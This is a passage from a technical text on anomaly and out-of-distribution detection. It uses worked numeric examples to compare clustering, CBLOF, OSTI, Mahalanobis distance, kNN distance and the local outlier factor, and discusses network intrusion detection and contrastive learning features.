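The total alone is not enough to choose K, because it keeps falling until every value has its own cluster. Two common approaches are to stop where the fall levels off, which here is clearly at K = 3, or to use a criterion that penalises each extra cluster, such as the Bayesian information criterion. Real data often have overlapping groups and no clear levelling-off point. Even where there is one, it marks the number of clusters that summarises the data well, and a handful of foreign inputs hardly affects that number. If the pair were two values among twelve thousand, giving it its own cluster might reduce the total less than splitting one of the big groups.

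The result also depends on the starting centres. With K = 2 and starting centres at 2 and 20.1, k-means puts the loose and tight groups together, leaves the pair in its own cluster and stops with a total of 178.2. Starting from 2 and 10.2, it merges the pair with the tight group and reaches 150.1. Engineers usually run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest total, which here would hide the pair inside the tight group's cluster.

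### DBSCAN: inputs that belong to no cluster

DBSCAN, an algorithm that Ester and colleagues published in 1996, doesn't need K and doesn't force every input into a cluster. The engineer chooses a radius and a minimum number of points, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each training value, count the values within the radius, including the value itself. If the count reaches the minimum, the value is a core point.
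2. Put core points that lie within the radius of each other in the same cluster. Clusters can grow through long chains of core points, so they can have any shape.
3. Add each remaining value that lies within the radius of a core point to that point's cluster, as a border point.
4. Label everything else as noise.

With a radius of 1 and a minimum of 3, the values 1, 2 and 3 in the loose group are core points, and 0 and 4 are border points. Every member of the tight group is a core point. Each member of the pair has only two values within the radius, itself and the other member, so both are noise.

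DBSCAN sorts a fixed dataset, so it is a method for auditing. Screening new inputs requires an added rule, and a natural one is to accept an input if it lies within the radius of a core point. Under this rule, the detector flags 5.5, which is 2.5 from the nearest core point, and accepts 11.0, which is 0.6 from the core point at 10.4. It also flags 20.1, which is only 0.1 from two training values, because neither is a core point.

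The engineer could instead add each new input to the dataset and run DBSCAN again, which reverses the result for 20.1. The values 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 now each have three values within the radius, so all three become core points and form a cluster. If 20.0 and 20.2 were the first readings in a faulty batch, the third faulty reading would make the whole batch look normal.

A single radius causes the same difficulty as a single bandwidth in kernel density estimation. A radius of 0.25 suits the tight group and correctly rejects 11.0, but it marks all five members of the loose group and the pair as noise, so seven of the twelve training values would count as foreign.

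Chandola and colleagues also make the more general criticism that these algorithms are designed to find clusters and produce anomalies only as a by-product. DBSCAN labels as noise any points its settings leave outside the clusters, and it doesn't check whether those points have anything in common with foreign inputs.

### CBLOF: combining size with distance

The cluster-based local outlier factor (CBLOF) addresses the conflict between size and distance by using both. He, Xu and Deng (2003), in *Discovering cluster-based local outliers*, designed it to run after a separate clustering step. It first divides the clusters into large and small ones. Sort them by size, so that |C₁| ≥ |C₂| ≥ … ≥ |C_K|, where |C| is the number of members. The boundary comes after cluster b if at least one of these conditions holds:

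|C₁| + … + |C_b| ≥ α·N

|C_b| / |C_{b+1}| ≥ β

Here N is the number of training inputs, and α and β are settings. The α condition holds when the large clusters together contain most of the data, and the β condition holds when the next cluster is much smaller than the last large one. Common settings are α = 0.9 and β = 5.

The score then depends on which kind of cluster the input belongs to:

- In a large cluster, the score is the cluster's size times the input's distance from the cluster's own centre.
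- In a small cluster, the score is the cluster's size times the input's distance from the centre of the nearest large cluster.

An input in the middle of a small cluster can therefore still get a high score, because its own centre no longer counts.

On the twelve values with K = 3, the common settings do not classify the pair as a small cluster. The two groups of five hold ten values, short of the 10.8 required by α = 0.9, and 5/2 is less than β. All three clusters therefore count as large, and 20.1 scores 0 because it is at the centre of its own cluster. Lowering α to 0.8 reduces the required number to 9.6, and the pair becomes a small cluster.

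| New input | Distance used, with α = 0.8 | Score with size weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 11.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 20.1 | 9.9 | 19.8 |

Now 20.1 is the strangest input with or without the weighting. But the weighting works against the method's purpose, because multiplying by cluster size lowers the scores of inputs in small clusters. If the training data contained 20.0 but not 20.2, the input 20.1 would have fewer neighbors, yet its score would fall from 19.8 to 9.9, below the score of the input 5.5. PyOD, a Python library of anomaly detectors, turns the weighting off by default because it can make the method miss outliers close to small clusters.

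Without the weighting, a cluster's size affects the score only by determining whether the cluster counts as large or small. A tiny change in α can then move an input's score from 0 to 9.9.

### Small clusters as network attacks

Security researchers tested the small-cluster assumption early, on computer networks. Attacks are hard to label and new kinds keep appearing, so a detector that learns from unlabeled traffic would be useful. Portnoy, Eskin and Stolfo (2001) built one in *Intrusion detection with unlabeled data using clustering*. *A Study on the Feature Selection of Network Traffic for intrusion Detection* (Ma, Tran and Sharma, 2008) reports that Portnoy and colleagues assumed that normal activity far outnumbers abnormal activity, and that the sample reflects the network's daily operation.

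Their system used fixed-width clustering, which reads the data only once. It takes each connection in turn and adds it to an existing cluster if the cluster's centre is within a chosen distance, called the width. Otherwise, the connection becomes the centre of a new cluster. The system then labels the largest clusters as normal and the rest as attacks. It gives each new connection the label of the nearest cluster.

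This is fast, but the result depends on the order of the data. With a width of 1 and the twelve values in ascending order, 0 starts a cluster and 1 joins it, 2 starts another and 3 joins that, and 4 starts a third. The value 4 is then alone in the smallest cluster in the dataset, smaller even than the pair. If 1 and 3 had come first, the rest of the loose group would have joined their clusters, and no value would be alone.

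Portnoy and colleagues tested the system on the KDD Cup 1999 dataset, drawn from network traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced to evaluate intrusion detectors. Each record describes one connection with 41 features, such as its duration, the amount of data sent, and statistics on traffic in the preceding two seconds. About 80% of the records are attacks, largely because every packet in some flooding attacks counts as a separate connection. This contradicts the assumption that attacks are rare, so the researchers removed most of them, leaving attacks at about 1 to 1.5% of the data.

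Ma and colleagues report that, on the filtered data, the system detected 40 to 55% of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.3 to 2.3% of normal connections. An undergraduate thesis with the same title, *Intrusion detection with unlabeled data using clustering* (2000), describes the false-positive rate as low. But when attacks are rare, even a low rate can make most alarms false. If 1,000 of 100,000 connections are attacks, a detector that catches half of them and flags 1.8% of the rest raises 500 correct alarms and about 1,780 false ones, so nearly four out of five alarms are false.

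Still, the system found around half of the attacks without using labels for training, far more than the 2% it would have caught by flagging 2% of connections at random. But because of the filtering, the test measured performance where the main assumption was known to be true. It doesn't provide a way to check that assumption on a network where nobody has counted the attacks.

Ma and colleagues cite better results on the same dataset for a fuzzy clustering method by Wang and Megalooikonomou, which had a 94% detection rate and a false-alarm rate below 4%. They also note that the method's description doesn't say how many features it used or whether it rescaled them, which makes the comparison with Portnoy and colleagues' results hard to interpret.

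Rescaling features can matter a lot, because those with large numerical values dominate the distances. Ma and colleagues tested this by clustering examples of each labelled type of connection separately, then matching test connections to the nearest type. Using k-means on all the feature groups they considered, they recognised 25.8% of normal connections from the raw values and 82.1% after rescaling each feature by its average deviation from the mean. Their experiment used labels, so it didn't test the small-cluster rule, but any detector that relies on k-means distances is sensitive to the same choice of units.

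### OSTI: low-weight components as outlier sets

Sarfraz, Birnbaum and colleagues (2025) return to the small-cluster assumption in *A Robust Unsupervised Method For Outlier Set Detection*, using a Gaussian mixture and an additional check. Their method, Outlier Set Two-step Identification (OSTI), is designed to detect only groups of outliers, not isolated points.

OSTI first fits a mixture and picks out every component whose weight, roughly its share of the data, is at or below a threshold. Sarfraz and colleagues recommend choosing the number of components, K, so that the average weight, 1/K, is slightly above this threshold. Their main tests used eight components and a threshold of 0.1, so only components somewhat smaller than average qualified.

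The second step checks that the candidate lies far from the rest of the data. OSTI computes D, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the candidate's centre to the mean of the whole dataset, using the whole dataset's covariance. It flags the candidate as an outlier set if D is improbably large for a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features.

OSTI compares D with the chi-square distribution, so it tests whether the centre of the candidate would be an outlier if it were a single point. Sarfraz and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the candidate and the dataset have the same mean, but that test would use n·D, because the mean of n randomly chosen points has covariance Σ/n. OSTI's requirement is much stricter and probably more useful, since nearly every component of a mixture has a mean that differs somewhat from the overall mean.

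The researchers tested OSTI on 8,000 synthetic datasets with two features. Each dataset had 1,500 ordinary points arranged in one of four shapes, plus either one extra group of 150 points or two of 75. The extra groups varied in position and spread, so some lay well outside the ordinary points and others overlapped them. OSTI averaged an F1 score of 0.92. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged groups that were real outlier sets, and recall, the share of real outlier sets that the method flagged. On average, 98.58% of the points in correctly flagged groups belonged to the extra groups.

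These are good results, but the datasets suited the method. A group of 150 makes up 9.1% of its dataset, just under the 10% threshold, although the researchers also tested groups a third of that size. The ordinary points came from overlapping clusters that merge into roughly one cloud, which a single mean and covariance can describe fairly well. A group counted as a true outlier set only if all of it, or under a looser definition its centre, lay outside the outer boundary of the ordinary points.

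The tests therefore could not show what happens to a foreign group in a gap inside the data. In the twelve-point example, a foreign group at 8.4 would lie in the empty space between the loose and tight groups, but D would be almost zero there because 8.4 is close to the overall mean, so OSTI would not mark the group as foreign however small it was. OSTI would also miss the actual pair. With three components, the pair's weight is 2/12, so it becomes a candidate if the threshold is 0.2. But its centre is only about 1.8 standard deviations from the overall mean, short of the 1.96 that a 5% significance level requires, because the distance between the two groups and the pair's own distance from them make the overall standard deviation large.

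Sarfraz and colleagues also compared OSTI with nine other methods on 3,000 simulated futures for the Indus River basin, described by water use for cotton and by water scarcity. Two small groups stand apart from the main cloud of points. OSTI and CBLOF both found them, but CBLOF also flagged two small groups at the edge of the main cloud, and its result depended heavily on its settings. OSTI's distance check helped here, though this was a single dataset and the right answer was visible by eye.

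### When a small cluster is legitimate

All of these small-cluster methods treat a group as foreign partly because it is small, so they can wrongly flag a rare but legitimate group, such as a backup that a company's network runs only once a month. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (2017) raises this problem for network security, where harmless activity can be anomalous and so cause false alarms.

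This problem gets worse as the number of rare legitimate groups grows. Suppose 1% of 10,000 road sign photographs are foreign. They show ten kinds of sign, with ten photographs of each, and forty rare domestic signs also have ten photographs each. Even if the clustering is perfect, a detector that flags clusters of ten or fewer finds every foreign photograph, but 400 of the 500 photographs it flags are domestic. No other size threshold would do better, because the foreign and rare domestic clusters are the same size.

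This may be close to the norm. Ma and colleagues describe network data as highly irregular, with a power-law distribution in which a few kinds of activity are very common and a great many are rare. Adding a distance check, as CBLOF and OSTI do, keeps rare groups that resemble common ones from being flagged, but it doesn't help with a domestic sign that looks as unusual as the foreign ones.

A flagged cluster may still be normal, so a flag can be treated as a request for review. In an audit, a reviewer can look at one or two photographs from each of the fifty flagged clusters and approve or reject the whole cluster, which is much less work than checking 500 photographs separately. Approved clusters count as normal from then on. This requires only fifty labels, but it depends on the clusters being pure. If a domestic cluster contains three foreign signs, approving it approves them too.

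An engineer could also defend the alarms on genuine signs by adopting Hodge and colleagues' view that a sign with very few training images is OOD with respect to the model. But a small group would then be evidence that the model has learned the sign poorly, rather than that the sign is foreign. That is a reasonable basis for a safety warning in a car, but a poor one for accusing somebody of attacking a network.

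### When a large cluster is an attack

The opposite error occurs when foreign inputs are numerous and alike. In a denial-of-service flood, an attacker sends so much traffic to a server that ordinary users cannot reach it. The connections are nearly identical, so they form a large, tight cluster. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection* notes that such floods break the assumption that attacks are rare.

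On the unfiltered KDD Cup data, the rule Portnoy and colleagues used would probably label the biggest floods as normal, since they would form some of the largest clusters. New connections from the same kind of flood would then be labelled normal too. The other two assumptions would not help, because the flood's connections belong to a cluster and lie close to its centre. A density-based detector trained on the same records would also accept them.

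Training on traffic from before the attack avoids this problem. The flood then has no cluster of its own, and a detector that measures distance from the centres can flag it when it arrives. But somebody has to know that the earlier traffic was clean, and a main reason for clustering unlabelled traffic was to avoid needing to know that.

Another remedy is to flag clusters that are unusually small or large and also lie far from the others. This would catch many floods, but a popular software update can also produce many similar connections in a short time.

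The most promising reply is to change what counts as one input. Suppose an attacker makes 100,000 connections to one server within a minute, while 500 other servers receive a few dozen each. If every connection is a separate record, the flood makes up most of the data. If each record instead summarises all the connections to one server in that minute, the flood becomes a single record with an enormous count, and the other 500 records look normal. The attack is then rare again, so a method based on any of the three assumptions could catch it, as long as the method doesn't force the lone record into a large cluster and then judge it only by that cluster's size.

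But the summary has to match the attack. Counting connections per server per minute exposes a flood aimed at one server, though it may miss an attacker who probes a network with one connection an hour, or who spreads the traffic over so many servers that no count stands out.

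## Distance: when remoteness from the training data marks an input as foreign

A distance-based detector measures how far an input lies from the training data and flags the input if that distance is too large. Unlike a clustering detector, it can work without dividing the data into groups. Because the training data are many points spread over a region, distance from them can be defined in different ways. Four measures are in common use: the distance to the nearest centre, the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the k-th nearest training input, and the local outlier factor, which compares an input's distance from its neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own neighbours.

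### Distance to the nearest centre

The centroid of a group is the average of its members, taken feature by feature. If the training data have K groups with centroids c₁, …, c_K, the OOD score is

s(x) = minⱼ ‖x − cⱼ‖

where ‖x − c‖ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the features of x and c. With the three k-means centres, this is the distance rule from the clustering example, which made 5.5 the strangest input. With a single centre at the overall mean of 8.43, the scores for 5.5, 11.0 and 20.1 are 2.9, 2.6 and 11.7. At the other extreme, every training input can be its own centre, and the score becomes the distance to the nearest training input.

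The score takes little compute, but features with large numerical values dominate it, as they do in k-means. Euclidean distance also ignores how the features vary together, and rescaling each feature separately doesn't fix that.

### Mahalanobis distance and correlated features

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. It is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix, as in the Gaussian density. With one feature, it is just the number of standard deviations between x and the mean.

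Suppose a detector describes each road sign in an image by its height and its width, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Tall signs are usually wide as well, so let the correlation be 0.9. One new sign is at (2, 2), which makes it unusually tall and unusually wide, and another is at (2, −2), unusually tall but unusually narrow. Both lie √8 ≈ 2.83 from the mean in Euclidean terms, and each feature on its own is two standard deviations out in both cases. For two such features with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

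D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For (2, 2), this gives (8 − 7.2)/0.19 = 4.21, so D is about 2.05. For (2, −2), it gives (8 + 7.2)/0.19 = 80, so D is about 8.94.

The two distances differ because the data form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal where height and width agree. The standard deviation is √1.9 ≈ 1.38 along that diagonal and only √0.1 ≈ 0.32 across it. Dividing 2.83 by each standard deviation gives the two distances. If the data are Gaussian, about 12% of signs lie further out than (2, 2), and about 4 in 10¹⁸ lie further out than (2, −2).

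The Mahalanobis distance stays the same if we change the units or replace the features with any reversible linear mixture of them, because Σ changes to match. This removes only part of Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density, since a nonlinear change, such as describing square signs by area instead of side length, can still change how inputs rank by distance.

The distance also treats the data as one cloud. For the twelve training values, it is 0.45 at 5.5, 0.40 at 11.0 and 1.80 at 20.1, so the two inputs beside groups of five look almost equally ordinary. Even the 1.80 is low, partly because the pair widens the overall spread, as it did in the OSTI example. Without the pair, the mean would be 6.1 and the standard deviation 4.2, and the distance at 20.1 would be 3.3. Robust estimators reduce this effect. The minimum covariance determinant, for example, computes μ and Σ from the subset of a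 chosen size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. That subset usually excludes the extreme inputs.

With d features, Σ has an inverse only if there are at least d + 1 training inputs, and the inverse is very unreliable if there are only slightly more than that. When there are too few inputs, engineers usually add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ or reduce the number of features.

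### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Measuring distance from individual training inputs avoids summarising the data with a mean or a set of centres. Knorr and Ng (1998), in *Algorithms for Mining Distance-Based Outliers in Large Datasets*, proposed an auditing rule that needs only a distance measure. An object is an outlier if at least a fraction p of the dataset lies further than D from it. In a dataset of N objects, this means that at most (1 − p)·N lie within D of an outlier.

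The distance rule can reproduce older statistical tests. For Gaussian data with standard deviation σ, Knorr and Ng show that p = 0.9988 and D = 0.13σ flag the same values as the three-standard-deviation rule. The distance rule also works when the data's distribution is unknown.

They tried it on statistics of players in the National Hockey League. In one run with five features, the rule flagged Alexander Mogilny, who had neither the highest nor the lowest value on any of them. For example, he had played 79 games, where the league range was 1 to 84, and scored 5 short-handed goals, where the range was 0 to 8. Only the combination was rare, as with the tall, narrow sign. But a user had chosen p and D to suit each run, possibly after several attempts, and there was no list of true outliers to check the results against.

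Two years later, Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim (2000), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*, objected that D is hard to choose and that the rule doesn't rank the outliers it finds. They proposed fixing the number of neighbours instead. The score is

dₖ(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training input to x. Their audit then reports the inputs with the largest scores, as many as the user wants to review.

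A kNN detector with threshold t makes the same decisions as a neighbour count with radius t, because the kNN distance of x exceeds t exactly when fewer than k training inputs lie within t of x. The advantage of the kNN version is that it scores every input before anyone has to choose t.

| New input | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 11.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 20.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.7 |

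The input 20.1 looks the most normal of the three at k = 1 and by far the strangest at k = 3. Its first two neighbours are the pair, but its third is 10.4, on the far side of an empty stretch. If the pair consists of faulty readings, they make the next such fault look normal as long as k is 2 or less. More generally, if the training data contains m similar foreign inputs, a detector with k ≤ m can miss further inputs of the same kind. Raising k lets the detector catch them, but it also flags inputs from any legitimate group with fewer than k members, so the problem of rare domestic signs remains.

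### The link between kNN distance and density

The kNN distance is a density estimate in another form. If the density hardly varies inside a small ball of volume V around x, the probability of landing in the ball is about p(x)·V. When the ball reaches just as far as the k-th nearest of n training inputs, it contains a share k/n of them. Setting the two equal gives

p(x) ≈ k/(nV)

an estimate that *Nonparametric Divergence Estimation with Applications to Machine Learning on Distributions* (2012) credits to Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry (1965). With d features and r = dₖ(x), the volume is V = π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. With one feature, the ball is an interval of length 2r. At k = 3, the estimate for 5.5 is 3/(12 × 7) ≈ 0.036, and for 11.0 and 20.1 it is 0.16 and 0.013.

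For a fixed k, the estimated density falls as r rises, so ranking inputs by kNN distance is the same as ranking them by this estimate. The objections to treating low density as a sign that an input is foreign therefore apply to kNN distance too.

*Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) contrasts two ways of estimating density with a ball. A kernel estimate with a flat kernel fixes the ball's volume and counts the inputs inside, as Knorr and Ng's rule does, while the kNN estimate fixes the count and lets the volume vary. The kNN estimate largely avoids the bandwidth problem in the twelve-point example. With k = 3, even the input 2.5, in the middle of the loose group, gets a sensible density of 0.083.

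How good is the estimate where a detector most needs it? Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, analysed its errors, using k − 1 in place of k to remove most of a small bias, which doesn't affect the ranking. They found two weak places:

- In the tails of a distribution, the k-th neighbour is far away, so the ball is large and the density varies a lot inside it. The estimate is really an average over the ball and can be far from the density at x.
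- Where the data have a sharp edge, part of the ball lies outside the data. At the end of an evenly filled interval, the estimate is only about half the true density. Zhao and Lai prove that if nobody knows where the edge is, no estimator of any kind can make its largest error vanish, however much data it has.

Far from the data, the estimate k/(nV) shrinks so slowly that its total over the whole space is infinite, although a real density must add up to 1. This does little harm to ranking, because an input that moves steadily away from all the data still gets a steadily higher score. But k/(nV) can't be read as a probability that far from the data. The estimate is also least reliable near an edge of the data, where telling ID from OOD is hardest.

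### The local outlier factor

The kNN estimate with k = 3 gives a density of 0.16 at 11.0, almost twice the density at 2.5. A detector based on kNN distance therefore ranks 11.0 as more normal than a value in the middle of the loose group, although 11.0 lies well outside the tight group. No threshold solves this. At k = 1, the threshold must be below 0.6 to flag 11.0, and in an audit it would also flag all five members of the loose group, which are 1.0 apart.

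*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) gives a two-dimensional version of this problem. Its dataset has a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and two stray points, one of which lies just outside the tight cluster. Suppose this stray is closer to the tight cluster than any loose point is to its nearest neighbour. If the radius in Knorr and Ng's rule is too small to reach from the stray to the tight cluster, the stray has no neighbours, but neither does any of the 400 loose points. If the radius is larger, the stray gains neighbours, and any setting that flags it also flags many of the loose points.

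Their remedy, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. It has three steps.

1. Compute the reachability distance from x to each of its k nearest neighbours o:

   reachₖ(x, o) = max{dₖ(o), ‖x − o‖}

This is the ordinary distance, except that it can't be smaller than the neighbour's own kNN distance. This minimum evens out chance differences among inputs very close to o.

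2. Average the reachability distances over the neighbours and take the inverse, which gives the local reachability density:

   lrdₖ(x) = 1 / ((1/k) Σₒ reachₖ(x, o))

3. Divide the neighbours' average density by the density of x:

   LOFₖ(x) = ((1/k) Σₒ lrdₖ(o)) / lrdₖ(x)

If several inputs tie for k-th place, all of them count as neighbours, and the averages use the total number of neighbours instead of k. A LOF near 1 means that the area around x is about as dense as the areas around its neighbours, and a LOF of 4 means that the neighbours' areas are, on average, four times as dense as that of x.

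Breunig and colleagues designed LOF for auditing. A detector can screen a new input by computing the densities of the training inputs once and then applying the three steps to the new input alone. With k = 2, the results for the twelve-point example are as follows.

The two nearest neighbours of 5.5 are 4 and 3. The distance to 4 is 1.5, but the distance from 4 to its own second-nearest neighbour is 2, so the reachability distance is the larger of the two, 2. The reachability distance to 3 is 2.5. These average 2.25, while the average reachability distance for both 4 and 3 is 1.5, so the LOF of 5.5 is 2.25/1.5 = 1.5.

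The neighbours of 11.0 are 10.4 and 10.3, at reachability distances of 0.6 and 0.7, which average 0.65. Each neighbour's own average is only 0.15, so the LOF of 11.0 is about 4.3. Although 11.0 is closer to the data than 5.5 is, it is much further out relative to the spacing of the group next to it.

For 20.1, the two nearest neighbours are 20.0 and 20.2. The second-nearest neighbour of each is 10.4, so their kNN distances are 9.6 and 9.8. LOF uses these instead of the true distances of 0.1, and their average is 9.7. The average for each neighbour is also 9.7, so the LOF is exactly 1.0. The input is very isolated, but LOF compares it only with two training values that are also very isolated.

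| Measure | 5.5 | 11.0 | 20.1 | Strangest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest of three centres | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 20.1 |
| kNN distance, k = 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| kNN distance, k = 3 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 9.7 | 20.1 |
| LOF, k = 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| LOF, k = 3 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 14.6 | 20.1 |

At k = 3, the neighbours of 20.1 include 10.4, whose surroundings are far denser, and the LOF rises to 14.6.

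An audit of the twelve values would have caught the pair even with k = 2. In an audit, a value isn't counted as its own neighbour, so 20.0 and 20.2 each have one neighbour from the pair and one from the tight group, which gives both a LOF of about 33. If an engineer removes them before screening begins, the LOF of 20.1 rises from 1.0 to 65. This helps if the pair was a fault, but if the two were rare, genuine readings, the next one like them will cause a false alarm.

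Breunig and colleagues prove that LOF is close to 1 deep inside a cluster with fairly even spacing. They also prove limits on LOF for any input x. The lower limit is the smallest reachability distance from x to its neighbours divided by the largest from those neighbours to their own neighbours. The upper limit is the largest reachability distance from x to its neighbours divided by the smallest from those neighbours to theirs. For the input 11.0, the limits are 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 0.7/0.1 = 7. The limits are close together when all the neighbours come from one cluster, but can be far apart when they come from clusters of different densities.

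If a training input has at least k identical copies, its reachability distances are all zero and its density is infinite. A network flood could easily produce that many copies. To avoid infinite densities, Breunig and colleagues suggest counting neighbours at k different positions.

The tests of LOF on real data are suggestive but small. On 375 players from the German football league, described by games played, goals per game and position, the third-highest LOF went to the goalkeeper Hans-Jörg Butt, who scored seven goals. That total would be unremarkable for a forward, but no other goalkeeper scored at all. A football expert found the top results meaningful, but nobody had decided beforehand which players ought to count as outliers, so we can't tell how many outliers LOF missed. On the hockey data, LOF ranked highest the same players that Knorr and Ng's rule had found, which suggests that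 the local comparison adds little when the data don't contain clusters of very different density.

### Choosing k

When estimating density, the number of neighbours, k, should grow with the amount of data, but more slowly. A small k makes the estimate depend on the chance positions of a few points, and a large k averages over too wide a region. For data with a sharp edge, Zhao and Lai find that the best k grows in proportion to n^(2/(d+2)), where n is the number of data points and d is the number of features. With two features, this is the square root of n, so a hundred times as much data requires ten times as many neighbours.

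For detection, k also determines how large a group has to be before its members count as normal. Breunig and colleagues recommend computing LOF for a range of k and keeping the highest value for each input. The bottom of the range should be at least 10, because with a smaller k even evenly spread data can contain points with a LOF well above 1. It should also be no larger than the smallest group the user would accept as a cluster. The top of the range should be the size of the largest group whose members could all be outliers.

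They illustrate this with three clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. The members of the smallest cluster are strong outliers for k between 10 and 35. The 35 points of the middle cluster look normal until k reaches 45, when the two smaller clusters together no longer contain enough neighbours and some must come from the largest. Whether those 35 points count as a cluster or a batch of outliers depends on the application, and the user decides this by choosing the range of k. The twelve-point example is too small for the advice, since with k = 10 every value would have neighbours in at least two groups.

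### Storage and search

A kNN detector has no model to fit, but it has to keep its training data and search them for each new input. Both kNN and Mahalanobis distances are in use on feature vectors from neural networks, as Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) note in *Catalyst*, and these vectors can be long. With a million training inputs and 2,048 features, the approximate costs are:

| Detector | Numbers stored | Multiplications per new input |
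|---|---|---|
| Nearest of three centres | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |
| kNN distance, exact search | 2 billion | 2 billion |

At four bytes per number, the kNN detector needs about 8.2 gigabytes and the Mahalanobis detector about 17 megabytes. LOF needs the same search as kNN, and for a single k it also stores two numbers for each training input, the input's kNN distance and its local reachability density.

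An audit has to find neighbours for every member of the dataset, so comparing every pair takes time proportional to n². Knorr and Ng's method abandons an object as soon as it has too many neighbours within distance D to be an outlier. Ramaswamy and colleagues keep a running list of the highest kNN distances. An object's provisional kNN distance can only fall as the search examines more data, so the search can drop the object once that distance is below the lowest on the list. Another of their algorithms first clusters the data and discards whole clusters that can't contain a top outlier. It ran more than ten times faster than their simpler algorithms.

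Early stopping can also speed up screening. Once the search has found k training inputs within the threshold, the detector can accept the new input without checking the rest. Ordinary inputs therefore tend to need less computation than flagged ones, because the detector can flag an input only after searching the whole training set.

Spatial indexes, which sort the data into nested regions so that a search can skip most of them, work well with few features. But Knorr and Ng cite a lower bound for common index trees under which a search takes time proportional to at least n^(1−1/d). For a million inputs, that is on the order of 1,000 steps with two features and 250,000 with ten. In the LOF experiments, an index gave nearly linear running times with two and five features but degenerated with ten and twenty. (With very many features, the distances themselves also become less informative, because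 near and far inputs differ less in distance.)

Engineers therefore often give up exactness:

- Approximate search looks only in the most promising parts of the data and usually finds most of the true neighbours. If it computes distances exactly, a missed neighbour can only make the kNN distance too large, so its errors lead to false alarms and not to missed foreign inputs. Setting the threshold with the same approximate search compensates for some of this.
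- Subsampling keeps a random part of the training data. By the formula k/(nV), keeping a tenth of the data and dividing k by ten leaves the density estimate about the same on average, but noisier. Rare groups may disappear altogether. If an engineer keeps six of the twelve training values at random, the chance of losing both members of the pair is 23%.
- Centres can stand in for points. With several thousand k-means centres, the distance to the nearest one approximates the distance to the nearest training input at a small fraction of the cost. But a centre has no record of how many inputs it replaces or how widely they were spread, and a detector that needs either has to store it separately.

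## Learned features: measuring distance inside a neural network

All the distances so far depend on which numbers describe an input. Suppose a detector compares greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels by their pixel values, with black as 0 and white as 1. One image shows a barrier with vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. In a second image, taken after the camera has moved sideways by one pixel, every black pixel has turned white and every white pixel black. The distance between the two images is √1024 = 32, the largest possible. A plain grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, is only 16 away from either of them, so by pixel distance each image of the barrier is closer to plain grey than to the other image of the barrier.

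Word counts have a similar problem. A bank's help system might receive "my card was declined" and "the payment did not go through", which describe the same trouble but share no words. If each sentence becomes a list of word counts, the two are √10 ≈ 3.2 apart. "My offer was declined", written by a house buyer, is only √2 ≈ 1.4 from the first sentence.

Raw pixels are sometimes enough, as when Just and Ghosal's single Gaussian separated photographs from house numbers perfectly. They work much less well when both sets are ordinary photographs and only the objects differ, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen, 2021) lists results for detectors trained on CIFAR-10 without labels and tested against CIFAR-100. Glow's density, computed from pixels, has an AUROC of 58.2%, and subtracting the compressed file size raises it to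 73.6%. Several detectors that use learned features reach about 90%.

Such detectors usually take an input's feature vector φ(x) from the network's penultimate layer, the last one before the output. This vector has 512 numbers in a ResNet-18 and 2,048 in the larger ResNet-50. The formulas for kNN and Mahalanobis distance stay the same, but the result now depends on the network's training, including whether it used labels.

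### Learning features without labels

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. SimCLR is the best-known version, and Chen, Gui and Fan (2023), in *Cluster-aware Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe its steps:

1. Take a batch of N images and make two altered copies of each, by cropping, changing the colours and blurring at random.
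2. Pass each copy through the main network, the encoder, to get a feature vector h. A small extra network, the projection head, turns h into a shorter vector z.
3. Adjust both networks so that the two copies of an image have similar vectors z, and copies of different images have dissimilar ones.

Detectors usually discard the projection head after training and keep h. For copy i and its partner j, the quantity to minimise is

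ℓ(i, j) = −log( exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) )

where the sum runs over every copy in the batch except i itself. Here s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and τ is a setting called the temperature.

In a batch of two images with τ = 0.5, suppose a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each copy of the other image. The loss for that copy is 0.34. If its similarity to the other image's copies is 0.8 instead, the loss is 0.97. Training therefore pushes the two images apart, even if both show cats, because it has no labels that group them together.

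The alterations also determine what the features ignore. Random changes of colour train the network to ignore colour, which makes foreign inputs harder to detect if they differ mainly in colour.

Supervised contrastive learning, or SupCon, changes one step of contrastive learning by treating all copies of all images with the same class label as partners, so it pulls images of cats together, for example. An ordinary classifier, trained to predict the label, also tends to gather each class into its own region. Both methods use labels to train the features, so only the scoring step can be label-free.

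### Why one cluster beat several

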